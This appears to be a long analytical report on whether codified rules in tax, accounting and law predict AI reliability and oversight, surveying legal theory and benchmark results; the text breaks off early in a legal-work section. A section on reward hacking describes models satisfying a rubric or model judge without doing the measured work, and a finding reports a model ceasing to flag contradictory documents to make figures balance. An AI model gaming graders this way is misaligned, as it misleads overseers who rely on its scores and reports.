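# Does how much a domain is governed by codified rules predict AI reliability and ease of oversight?

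## What it means for work to be codified, and how to grade a task

Codification is the degree to which written, authoritative rules settle the right answer to a task. Tax, accounting and much of law are highly codified because statutes, regulations and published standards determine many of the answers. Policy analysis and diplomacy depend mostly on judgment, and their written rules seldom determine a single answer. Organisations now give both kinds of work to AI systems, chiefly large language models (programs trained on very large bodies of text) and agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as search and spreadsheets. Anyone deciding how far to trust such a system in a given field would like a rough guide that doesn't require their own testing, and the presence of written rules is an obvious candidate.

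Codified rules seem likely to predict where AI is reliable and easy to oversee. A tax bill has a correct figure that a second person can work out and compare, whereas two able advisers can read the same file and recommend opposite policies. Whether the rules are a good guide depends on what counts as a rule and what "reliable" means. Judging this also requires grading individual tasks instead of whole professions. Legal theorists and early AI researchers drew most of the necessary distinctions long before language models existed.

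### Rules, standards and doubtful cases

A rule's content is set before a case arises ("file by 15 April"), while a standard's content is settled only when someone applies it ("take reasonable care"). *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the content in advance. Standards cost more afterwards, because both people deciding how to act and adjudicators judging past conduct have to interpret them. When an AI system applies a rule and a reviewer checks the result, both rely on content the lawmaker has already worked out. With a standard, each has to work out what it requires, and they may reach different answers.

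The length of a rulebook is a poor sign of how codified the work is. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when the law acquires that detail. A flat speed limit is a crude rule. The standard of reasonable care can be very detailed, because a court judging a driver may weigh the weather, the load and the state of the road. A one-line table can settle a question that a thousand-page code leaves open because its decisive step depends on the word "reasonable".

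*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) uses the term "bound determinations" for questions that leave no room for competing interpretations. One of its examples is the German law of deadlines. Suppose a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on 31 January 2026. February has no 31st, so the period ends on the last day of the month, the 28th. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. Every competent lawyer with the same letter and code will reach that date, which is what it means for a task to have a determinate answer.

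Most rules are less clear at the edges. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but deduction alone can't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, because someone first has to decide whether they count as vehicles. Hart called the clear cases the core and the unclear cases around them the penumbra. Philosophers of law use the term open texture for the property of general terms that leaves some cases unsettled. Even cases that seem to be in the core can be uncertain. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts the reply of Hart's critic Lon Fuller, who supposed that some patriots wanted to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the rule forbids the memorial.

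Penumbras also shrink as courts decide cases. Heydari and Leowald, drawing on the philosopher John Horty, describe a court that has held a moped to be a prohibited vehicle because it is motor-powered and fast enough to endanger pedestrians. A later court then has to treat a motorised scooter the same way. Whether an ambulance is prohibited remains open, because it raises a consideration that no earlier case weighed. How codified a body of law is therefore depends on the date, and can increase without any change to the statute. Heydari and Leowald also argue, but do not measure, that determinate rules govern most legal reasoning in mature legal systems.

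### Rules that settle the answer and rules that limit the moves

A field can have many rules and still be only slightly codified in the sense that matters here, because rules can limit what people may do without determining what they should do. A tax table gives the tax owed on an income, whereas the rules of chess fix how a bishop may move and leave the player to find a good move. Suits, in *What Is a Game?*, included this kind of rule in his definition of playing a game, which is to pursue a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit. Treaty procedure works similarly. Written provisions can fix who may sign, how many parties must ratify and by what date, and a negotiator can comply with all of them while making a ruinous concession.

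Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) approaches the same problem from the solver's side. It lists six marks of a well-structured problem: (1) there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to run it; (2) the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between; (3) the solver can represent the possible moves; (4) the solver can represent any knowledge it acquires on the way; (5) if the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of each act with complete accuracy; and (6) all of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these marks. For example, an architect designing an original house has no definite test of success and no fixed list of materials to choose from, and can never predict from the drawings exactly how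 the finished building will behave.

Simon denied that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Choosing a single chess move is well structured if the best move is defined by some approximate scoring formula, but playing a whole game is ill structured because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. He also thought that how well structured a problem is depends on the power of the solver. Chess supports this, since the programs he could fairly call modest in 1973 have successors that no human can beat, though the rules of the game have not changed. This is a reason to define codification by what the rules settle rather than by what a machine can do easily. Otherwise, the claim that codified work suits AI would be true by definition.

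Chess is an awkward case for that claim in another way, because its rules do not determine the best move and machines mastered it anyway. They were helped by an undisputed result at the end of every game. A clear and early verdict may therefore matter more than written rules. Tax and accounting often have both, but other domains have one without the other often enough that a grading procedure has to record them separately.

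Lynch, Ashley and colleagues combine Hart's idea with Simon's in *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*. They call a problem ill-defined when its essential concepts, relations or criteria are underspecified, open-textured or intractable, so that the solver has to recharacterise them before starting. Simon had similarly argued that problems start out ill-structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them. For example, a tax return is well structured by the time software processes it because a person has already sorted the receipts into the right boxes.

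### Reliability, overseeability and reward hacking

Reliability means how often a system is right, and whether it stays right when someone repeats the task or changes it slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure has serious consequences. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way across repeated runs under identical conditions. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in another order, or a user rewords the request. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that a user can tell when to check its work. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is how often the system breaks the constraints on a task and how severe the results are.

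All four are separate from accuracy, and their formula for consistency of outcome shows why we need to measure both. If *p* is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. One that succeeds every time scores 1, but so does one that fails every time.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). On τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings, overall reliability improved moderately over that period. On GAIA, a set of open-ended research and file-handling tasks, it barely improved. This fits the idea that structure helps, and the researchers suggest structure as one possible explanation, but they note that differences in difficulty or test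 procedure could produce the same gap. They also had to discard 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys, which make grading unreliable even when a task is governed by rules.

Overseeability is how easily and accurately a person or tool can tell whether an AI output is acceptable. An easy review is not always an accurate one, since a reviewer can skim a persuasive memo in two minutes and learn very little. Heydari and Leowald's concept of an auditable system is close to the accuracy part of this definition. Such a system exposes a trace that shows the rule, the facts to which the system applied it, and the result at each step. Where a standard governs the step, the trace still shows the reviewer where the system made a judgment, but not whether that judgment was sound.

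Reward hacking means earning a high score from a grader or training signal without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so a model can learn to exploit any gap between the grader and the goal. For example, the grader may be a rubric, a list of separate checks usually written by experts. If one check is that a policy memo "considers costs", a paragraph headed "Costs" may pass without giving an estimate. Heydari and Leowald argue that the danger grows when a second model or a human rater has to judge correctness, because a capable system learns to satisfy the judge instead of the underlying standard.

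### Three predictions

If codification is a good guide to trust, AI systems should do codified work more accurately than work that rests on judgment. The reasoning is that rules supply an answer to aim at, and that the system can learn from a large stock of worked cases with settled results. Psychologists have long looked for something similar in people: Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that how well experts perform depends on characteristics of the task as well as on the expert. Against this stands the fact that codified work is often exacting. A memo with one weak paragraph is still a usable memo, but a return with one wrong entry is a wrong return, and a long chain of simple rules gives many chances to slip. People slip too. Heydari and Leowald cite figures from an Oregon liability insurer in which missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims against lawyers,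 though the calculation is purely mechanical. (Some of those lawyers presumably calculated the date correctly and forgot it.)

Codified work should also be easier to audit. A reviewer can recompute a tax figure or look up the provision behind it, and Kaplow argues that consulting a rule costs less than working out what a standard requires. But a reviewer who knows how to treat a business expense still needs evidence that a particular dinner was for business.

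Finally, codified work should be harder to reward-hack. Heydari and Leowald propose training legal AI against a formal verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an output by fixed logic. They argue that such a verifier cannot reward an output it cannot certify. They concede that the formal version of a law may encode the wrong rule, in which case the verifier will consistently certify wrong answers. Kaplow discusses how rules tend to cover some conduct they should not and miss some that they should, and tax shelters exploit these gaps. A written rule gives an honest system a target, but it can also help a system that is looking for ways to satisfy the rule's wording without serving its purpose.

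### Grading a single task

Four questions are enough to grade most tasks. They come from the theory above, not from an established scale. Two people may well grade the same task one step apart.

Grading a task starts with whether its rules are written, complete and consistent. Rules are incomplete when none covers the case, and inconsistent when two cover it and give different answers. Catala, a programming language for statutes, returns a separate error for each. A task gets a high grade if the rules yield one answer once the facts are fixed, a middle grade if they set a range or settle only some parts, and a low grade if they only limit what can be done or do not exist. The next consideration is whether an authority decides disputes. A tax tribunal or an appeal court can settle borderline questions, which supports a middle grade for work that the text alone would leave open.

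The two remaining questions do not change the grade, but the answer to either can make a prediction wrong, so a grader should record both answers beside the grade. The first question is whether the system is given the facts or must find them. The second is whether the true answer becomes known at once, in a year, or never.

| Task | Rules | Authority | Facts | True answer known | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
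| Simple tax return (one salary, no unusual deductions) | Written; complete for this case | Tax office, then courts | Given on standard forms | At once, by recomputation | High |
| Month-end close | Written, with estimates left to judgment | Finance chief, then auditor | Scattered across ledgers, invoices and bank records | Days for most entries, years for some | High to middle |
| Criminal sentence | Written range, discretion inside it | Trial court, then appeal court | Contested at trial | Never, apart from the court's own decision | Middle |
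| Policy memo | Few, mostly on form | None on the merits | Incomplete and disputed | Years later, if at all | Low |
| Crisis negotiation | Limits on permitted moves | None that binds both sides | Partly hidden by the other side | Outcome soon; the better alternative never | Low |

The month-end close, in which an accounting team reconciles its accounts and finalises the books for the month, is the least uniform of the five tasks. Matching a bank statement to the ledger has one right result, but the team has to estimate how much of an overdue invoice a customer will pay, and the accounting standard that requires the estimate does not set the amount. A grader would do better to grade the parts of the close separately than to average them.

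Sentencing combines a rule with a standard in a single decision. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, and they note that the same charge leads to markedly different sentences depending on culpability, harm and local practice. No later event reveals what the right sentence was. *How generalizable is good judgment?* explains that researchers in such fields fall back on "silver standards": a good judge should at least treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently. This tests consistency, so a judge who is uniformly too harsh will pass.

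The memo is difficult even before the analyst starts on an answer, because part of the job is deciding what the question is. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* describes methods for doing this when a policy problem arrives without a clear structure. In the negotiation, an opponent is also trying to define the question, and foreign policy is hard to evaluate for other reasons as well.

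These grades apply to tasks, not whole professions. The same tax adviser may prepare a simple salary return (high), set a defensible price for a patent that one subsidiary sells to another (middle), and advise a client whether to fight the tax office or settle (low). A diplomat does highly codified work when checking whether enough states have ratified a treaty for it to enter into force.

In financial valuation, a single spreadsheet can contain both codified and uncodified work. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, took companies that two or three professional analysts had valued independently, and graded each analyst's model using another's as the answer key. The median score across 108 such pairings was 0.33 out of 1. Some parts of a model are mechanical, such as making the balance sheet balance and matching past figures to the accounts. Lu and colleagues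 compared the other parts and found that analysts agreed less on quantities that were further from anything observable. Their figures for the risk-free interest rate, which is largely visible in the market, matched within tolerance in 66% of pairings. Revenue forecasts for the next year matched in 47%, and the overall discount rate, which converts future cash into present value, matched in 13%. The tax rate might seem like something an analyst can look up, but it matched in only 32%.

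### Expert agreement as the measure

Lu and colleagues' method suggests a way to check a grade against evidence. If the rules settle the answer, competent experts with the same facts should reach the same result; if the experts scatter, the rules probably did not settle it, however many there were. Raw agreement overstates the case, because two people who both accept most things will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

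κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two experts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes.

Suppose two experts review the same 100 AI-drafted answers and each accepts 70. By chance they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so *p*ₑ = 0.58. If they agree on 90 answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.76. If they agree on 70, kappa is only (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.29, because chance alone would produce about 58 agreements.

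The labels for kappa values are conventions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) gives "fair" as the usual label for values between 0.2 and 0.4, which is generous for anything a client has to rely on. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) treats values of 0.64 to 0.84 among three financial professionals as high consensus. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer passes. If two experts each accept 95 of 100 answers and agree on 90, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is slightly below zero. It is therefore sensible to report the raw agreement rate alongside kappa.

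The Thai bar examination provides an unusually clean test of whether graders agree more when written rules cover the answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners mark the same 15 essay answers using the same official grading regulation and model answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles several raters and graded scores. Alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers where the regulation prescribed how to mark, and −0.34, worse than chance, on the other five. The regulation had no rule for answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of ten, while the third gave them 1 or 2. The sample is tiny, but the profession, examiners and subject were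 the same for both groups of answers.

The same study shows why the experts in the calculation should be people, since agreement among models does not show that a question has one answer. When three leading models marked those 15 answers, their alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners, because their marks followed the majority reading. None of the 26 models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried reproduced the minority examiner's marks.

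Agreement can also be low in a field full of rules. *SteuerLLM* (2026) reports that three evaluators with a background in German tax law graded 20 statements from examination answers and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.367 (another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed most over statements that were only partly right. Tax law may well have determined the correct answers, but it did not determine how much credit a partly right answer deserves, so a grader should treat doing the task and marking it as separate tasks.

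Some early evidence suggests that AI performs better where people agree more. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared human and model annotations of 14 tendencies in legal reasoning. On the five where people agreed most (76% to 81% of the time), models also agreed with people most (75% to 79%). On the tendency where people agreed least (51%), models agreed with people 48% of the time. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model cannot match two people who disagree. But a model that always matched one of them would still have averaged about 75% agreement with the two, so human disagreement does not explain the whole drop.

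Experts can agree and still be wrong, because they can share the same training, rubric or mistake. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert forecasts for which the real values later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed. A low kappa is therefore more informative for grading a task than a high one. It is good evidence that the rules leave the answer open, while a high kappa may mean that the rules settle the answer or only that the experts had the same training.

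## Measuring accuracy in tax and accounting

In July 2025, leading language models got most simple tax returns wrong. These returns are about as codified as professional work gets, so if written rules make AI accurate, the effect should show there first. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 51 invented US federal returns for the 2024 tax year and compared the results with those of conventional tax software. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 32% of the returns correctly.

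The test left out much of what makes tax preparation laborious. Bock and colleagues, who worked at the tax-software company Column Tax, took the cases from its test suite. They supplied every wage figure, investment gain and date of birth in labelled fields, so the models didn't have to collect documents or question a client. The households were fairly simple and owed no state income tax. The models only had to follow the official instructions line by line. Gemini got 81% of the checked lines right, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expects every line to be right, and a single early mistake often made later lines wrong.

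Many of the near misses came from not using the tax table. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 calculated 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the rest, for a total of $2,789. The IRS instructions require anyone with a taxable income under $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. When Bock and colleagues allowed an error of $5 on each line, Gemini's score rose from 32% to 52%. The models also made calculation errors, as well as errors in determining who qualified for benefits such as the Child Tax Credit, which has long eligibility rules.

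### Filling in a return and programming one

Fifteen months later, newer models working unaided did only slightly better. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, ran a version of the same benchmark for the 2025 tax year. OpenAI's GPT-6 completed 38% of returns correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each completed 40%. With web search, GPT-6 rose to 66%, Opus 5.5 to 64% and Fable 5.1 to 48%.

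Accuracy improved much more when Han and colleagues instead had the model translate the tax forms and their instructions into a program, with one small function for each box on a form. They ran the program on practice returns from an open-source tax package, found each box with a wrong value, and had the model rewrite the function behind it. Once every box matched, they froze the program and tested it on returns that they hadn't used to develop it. GPT-6's program got all of them right, and its first draft scored 95%.

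Other models gained less from this method. Opus 5.5 reached 85% and Fable 5.1 reached 72.5%, but they reached 95% and 92.5% with a simpler procedure in which the model debugs its program as a whole. A small open model, Qwen 3.6 8B, never produced a program that completed any return correctly. The comparison with unaided work is also slightly inexact, because the paper gives the number of test returns as 51, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the unaided runs and 40 for the programs.

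Even so, the result suggests that codified rules may be useful because a model can turn them into software. The same model that failed on most returns when it applied the rules itself could write software that applied them without error. This works only where the rules settle the answer, since nobody can write a comparable function for "take reasonable care". A model filling in returns can make a new mistake on each one, whereas a faulty program makes the same mistake for every taxpayer in the same position until someone corrects it. Han and colleagues point out that agreement on a finite set of returns does not prove that a program is right for every taxpayer.

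Real tax preparation also requires noticing which facts are missing, and *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that step. (An earlier version, *TaxBench*, was still in progress in July 2026.) For each of 55 invented taxpayers, the agent receives partial information, an empty workbook and a collection of IRS guidance. It can get the rest of the information only by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what the agent asks. Of the nine models tested, Opus 5.5 completed the most returns with every key field correct, at 64.0%. Fable 5.1 had the highest share of individual key fields correct, at 91.9%.

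The stronger models' errors were concentrated in a few topics. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental expense deduction was 5.2 times its average. Someone deciding whether to trust a system with a particular return would learn more from its error rate on the deductions in that return than from its overall score.

### Questions about tax law

Tax advisers also answer questions. *TaxEval*, a long-running test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, measures this skill with 1,223 test questions. An AI model grades both the answers and the reasoning. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have levelled off. On 1 September 2026, the best score was 80.4%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

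The best AI model gets one in five questions wrong on Vals AI's tax test, but the limit may lie in the test rather than in the models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 74.5%, and many far more capable models have scored about the same. At least one of the test's published answers also appears to be wrong. The question describes a married couple with $300,000 of other income in 2023 who receive $20,000 of taxable interest and make a $40,000 profit on a work of art. Vals AI's answer is that they owe $18,280 on the investment income, which it reaches by taxing the interest at 24% and the profit at 28%, then adding a 3.8% investment tax on both. However, 28% is only the maximum rate for gains on collectibles. The couple's total income of $360,000 falls within the 24% bracket, so the profit is taxed at 24% too. The correct total therefore appears to be $16,680, but a model that gave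 this answer would have been marked wrong.

One doubtful answer does not account for the missing 20%, but it suggests that the answer key contains errors, as τ-bench's did.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, published in September 2026, is harder and more like the work of a corporate tax department. Its main test set has 193 questions, mostly on US federal corporate tax. An agent can search the web, retrieve statutes and regulations by citation, read documents and use a calculator for up to three hours before submitting a written answer. Tax professionals wrote a rubric for each question, with anywhere from 3 to 89 checks and a mean of 23.6. Each check carries a weight of 1 to 3, and about 40% are "must-pass" checks, such as naming the controlling section of the tax code. Missing any one of these reduces the rubric score to zero. A model judge does the grading, and the score for a question is

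task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

where citation quality is the share of cited sources that turn out to be real, authoritative documents. An answer whose citations are all fictitious can therefore keep 70% of its rubric score.

Fable 5.1 ranked first among 18 models, with an average partial-credit score of 77.64%. Its all-pass score, the share of questions on which it met every check, was 49.22%. Claude Opus 5 came second, with 75.06% and 45.60% on the same two measures, and no other model had an all-pass score of 40% or higher.

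The benchmark also allows a comparison within a single profession. Vals AI describes three of its six categories as bounded tasks with one answer for the agent to find. In the other three, the answer depends on weighing authorities against each other. If codification helps, agents should do better on the first group.

| Category | Kind of answer | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and calculations | Locatable | 30 | 87.97% |
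| Rule and source lookup | Locatable | 30 | 81.29% |
| Forms and filings | Locatable | 30 | 73.18% |
| Current and temporal analysis | Weighs authority | 30 | 81.21% |
| Fact-pattern analysis | Weighs authority | 43 | 79.29% |
| Controversy and precedence | Weighs authority | 30 | 71.08% |

The best scores average about 81% for locatable answers and 77% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to rely on. Scores on single questions could plausibly have a standard deviation of 35 points, because one missed check can turn a good answer into a zero. An average over 90 questions would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. Scores also vary more within each group than between the two. Forms and filings, where written instructions specify what to submit, was harder than two of the three categories that require weighing authority.

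The amount of research an agent did was a poor predictor of its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol made 113 tool calls per question, more than twice as many as any of the three leaders, and scored 68%. Many of its calls were general web searches, while the leaders relied more on retrieving statutes and regulations and reading primary documents.

How complete an answer must be is also a matter of judgment. One public question asks whether New York and California refund a partner's tax credit when it exceeds the tax the partner owes. Only New York does. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those failed the same must-pass check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one partnership, although the question doesn't mention a second partnership. An experienced adviser might well cover the point anyway, but, as with the German tax examination answers, the law doesn't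 determine how many marks an answer should lose for omitting it. An all-pass score of 49% therefore means that about half the answers lacked something the experts wanted, but some of those answers may still have given the correct tax treatment.

### Closing the books

Bookkeeping involves less legal argument and more searching through records. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fictional companies at month-end close, each with its own ledgers, invoices, bank statements and accounting software. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records or working out which expenses belong to the month. An agent receives a short request without a list of files, and needs to find and read seven or eight of them on average. A model judge grades each task on an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail checks, and it agreed with experts on 97% of checks.

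Nine models attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 had the best average in July 2026, meeting 56.4% of the checks, but it fully completed only 9.5% of tasks on a single attempt. No model completed more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct result.

These tasks appear to have determinate answers. Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of them, with only the company files, to accountants who had not seen them before. The accountants' answers matched the official ones on 19 tasks and differed on 3 of 19 checks on the remaining task. Judged by expert agreement, the work is highly codified, but the models still failed most of it.

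However, the scores don't estimate how well AI would do ordinary bookkeeping. The researchers started with 599 tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept only the companies with the hardest ones. Scores on the hard tasks have since risen. *APEX Benchmarks*, a page from Mercor, the company that runs the test, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes 100 tasks instead of 160, and an average over four attempts instead of three. Mercor adds that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

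Most of the failures were reasoning errors that better access to the records would not have prevented. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failed attempts by the three leading models and attributed 53 to reasoning and none to misusing a tool. A software environment designed for accounting raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points.

APEX-Accounting measures bookkeeping, so it provides little evidence of how well AI handles accounting standards, the rules that govern what a company reports. The main ones are US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) and the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) state in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that the benchmark excludes tax, audit, consolidated accounts and external reporting. The benchmark's fictional companies follow GAAP, but the tasks concern their daily records.

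Professional exams test knowledge of standards more directly, and models were passing them by 2023. Benchek and colleagues cite a result from that year in which GPT-4, shown ten worked examples, averaged 85.1% across four accounting qualifications, including the US certified public accountant exam. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and usually stand alone, which may explain why a model can pass the exam but still be unable to close the books.

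*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a bundle of invoices, contracts and bank statements, from which the model must write journal entries (records of individual transactions) and produce a balance sheet. Some bundles involve the GAAP rules on revenue from customer contracts, leases or deferred tax. The test fixes every choice of accounting policy in advance, so each consistent bundle has exactly one correct balance sheet. The best of six models, GPT-5, produced it 46% of the time, though all six now have stronger successors.

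One model, Gemini 3 Flash, got about nine in ten balance sheets right at the easiest level and almost none at the hardest. The harder bundles contain more of the difficult standards, but also more documents and more links between them, so it is unclear from these scores which of these caused the drop.

The same study found that a model can apply accounting rules correctly and still report the wrong totals. DeepSeek Chat wrote entries that implied the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases but reported the correct balance sheet in only 7%, often because it recorded the transactions properly and then added them up wrongly. When Tumpati and colleagues had ordinary software recompute the totals and show the discrepancies, three models that made this kind of mistake improved by 30 to 33 points. However, some bundles contained contradictory documents, which the models were supposed to report. Claude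 Haiku 4.5's rate of identifying these contradictions fell by 52 points after it received the feedback, apparently because the feedback encouraged it to make the figures balance.

### Why long chains of clear rules still fail

A system can be very accurate on each step and still get most long tasks wrong. Suppose a task has *n* checks, the system has the same probability *p* of passing each, and passing one has no effect on the chance of passing another. The probability of passing all of them is

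*P*(all correct) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.97 and *n* = 24, *pⁿ* = 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48. A system that errs on three checks in a hundred would make at least one error in about half its answers. It would need to pass 99.8% of the checks to get 95% of its answers entirely right.

These figures are close to the results on Tax Agent Bench, where the average question has 23.6 checks and the best all-pass score is 49%. A system that is 97% accurate on each check would also pass all nine or ten must-pass checks on a typical question about 75% of the time and then earn nearly full credit, for an average partial-credit score of about 73%. Fable 5.1 scored 78%. Some of this match is luck, because the rubrics vary so much in length, but it shows that a system can fail many whole questions even if it usually applies individual rules correctly.

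The formula greatly underestimates task completion on APEX-Accounting. If an agent passed each check independently 56.4% of the time, it would complete a 13.7-check task 0.04% of the time, but Fable 5 completed 9.5% of tasks. Its errors must cluster, so that some tasks have many failed checks and others have none. This happens partly because tasks differ in difficulty and partly because several checks can depend on the same step. For example, an agent that enters the wrong wage on a tax return will also get the total income, taxable income and tax wrong.

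One measure of the clustering is the number of independent checks that would produce the same results, which is ln(share of tasks fully correct) / ln(share of checks passed).

| Test and system | Checks passed | Tasks fully correct | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxCalcBench 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2% | 32.4% | 5.4 |
| TaxCalcBench 2026, GPT-6 unaided | 83.2% | 38.0% | 5.3 |
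| TaxCalcBench 2026, GPT-6 with web search | 88.6% | 66.0% | 3.4 |
| APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 4.1 |

On this rough measure, the 13.7 checks in an average bookkeeping task behave like about four independent checks. Multiplying the accuracy of every small step therefore gives a forecast that is too pessimistic. A better forecast would count the few decisions on which the rest of the task depends.

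Even when errors cluster, the final figure can still be wrong because it depends on every earlier step. *Realm*, a tax benchmark from micro1, which sells training data, grouped its checks by stage of the calculation. Three leading models of April 2026 passed about 50% of checks on copying figures from source documents, 40% on intermediate totals such as adjusted gross income, and 23% on the final values clients care about most, such as the tax due or the refund.

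Repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. Fable 5 solved 20% of the bookkeeping tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it would have solved 55% if it had the same 9.5% chance on every task. Running the system again will therefore seldom solve a task it has already failed. It completed only 1.9% of tasks on all eight attempts, so it failed at least once on most of the tasks it could do.

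### Typical errors

Many answers fail because they leave something out, even though everything they state is true. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers on Tax Agent Bench, averaging 956 words, and had the lowest all-pass score, at 20.7%. Vals AI interprets this as a sign of omissions more than wrong statements. Writing more does not reliably fix the problem, since the model Inkling averaged 1,809 words and scored 43.5% on partial credit. The experts' reference answers met every check in an average of 601 words, but this comparison favors the experts because tax professionals wrote both the answers and the rubrics.

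More surprisingly, in seven of the 74 bookkeeping failures that Benchek and colleagues examined, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. In another failure, Muse Spark 1.1 allocated a cost correctly and then rescaled the weights, which made the allocation wrong. A reviewer who looks only at the final entry would not know that the correct figure had appeared earlier.

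Other errors come from relying on the wrong authority. In tax, this can mean citing a rule that does not control the case. GPT 5.5 scored 44% on rule and source lookup, while the best model in that category, GLM 5.3, scored 81%. Similar errors occur in bookkeeping, where many entries need someone's authorisation. One fictional organisation held $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. Fable 5 released the money based on a programme director's report, although only the donor could give permission.

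In a task set in a fictional law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether the firm had recorded certain client costs as assets. It found the account for such costs empty in both the ledger and the supporting schedule, and concluded that no adjustment was needed. The account was empty because the firm had wrongly treated $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense. The model had seen the bills but never opened the document on how to treat them. Its answer met 11 of the 24 checks and missed the one error the task was designed around.

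Rules also go out of date. The limit on deducting state and local taxes rose from $10,000 to $40,000 for most US filers in 2025, so a model that relies on older training data will apply the wrong limit and give no sign of doubt. Access to current documents added 7.3 points to GPT-6 Astra's score for complete returns on TaxLab. Web search added 28 points to GPT-6's score in Han and colleagues' test, although some of those points may have come from finding the official tax table. On Tax Agent Bench, where every agent could look up current law, questions about recent changes were among the easier ones.

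Tax rules sometimes require an older figure than the latest one. On one return in the 2025 benchmark TaxCalcBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated a health-insurance credit using the 2024 federal poverty level of $15,060. The return was for 2024, but the rules for the credit call for the previous year's level, $14,580.

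## Separating rule application from discretion in legal work

Law allows a closer test of codification than tax does, because the same profession, and often the same case, involves both applying rules and exercising discretion. A statute may set a defendant's deadline to appeal but let the judge choose between a fine and several years in prison. If written rules make AI reliable, systems should do better at applying rules than at exercising discretion, even though lawyers with the same training handle both.

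In a criminal judgment, the court first applies rules to decide which offence the facts amount to, then uses discretion to set a sentence. Statutes list the elements of each offence (what has to be true for someone to be guilty of it), and a charge stands only if every element is present. The court chooses the sentence, often within a range, by weighing the circumstances. The first step is much more codified than the second, though it still takes judgment because an element such as "dishonestly" has borderline cases.

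### Charges and sentences

JusticeAxis, a collection of 256 criminal cases that Tu and colleagues published in October 2026, scores the two steps separately. Each case file contains a recording or footage that a court or public agency released, along with background, the statutes that might apply and comparable precedents. The researchers replaced names with aliases and withheld the charge and outcome. A model has to name the charge, the disposition (the type of outcome, such as prison or probation) and the exact sentence, and give its reasons. Tu and colleagues tested models on 128 of the cases.

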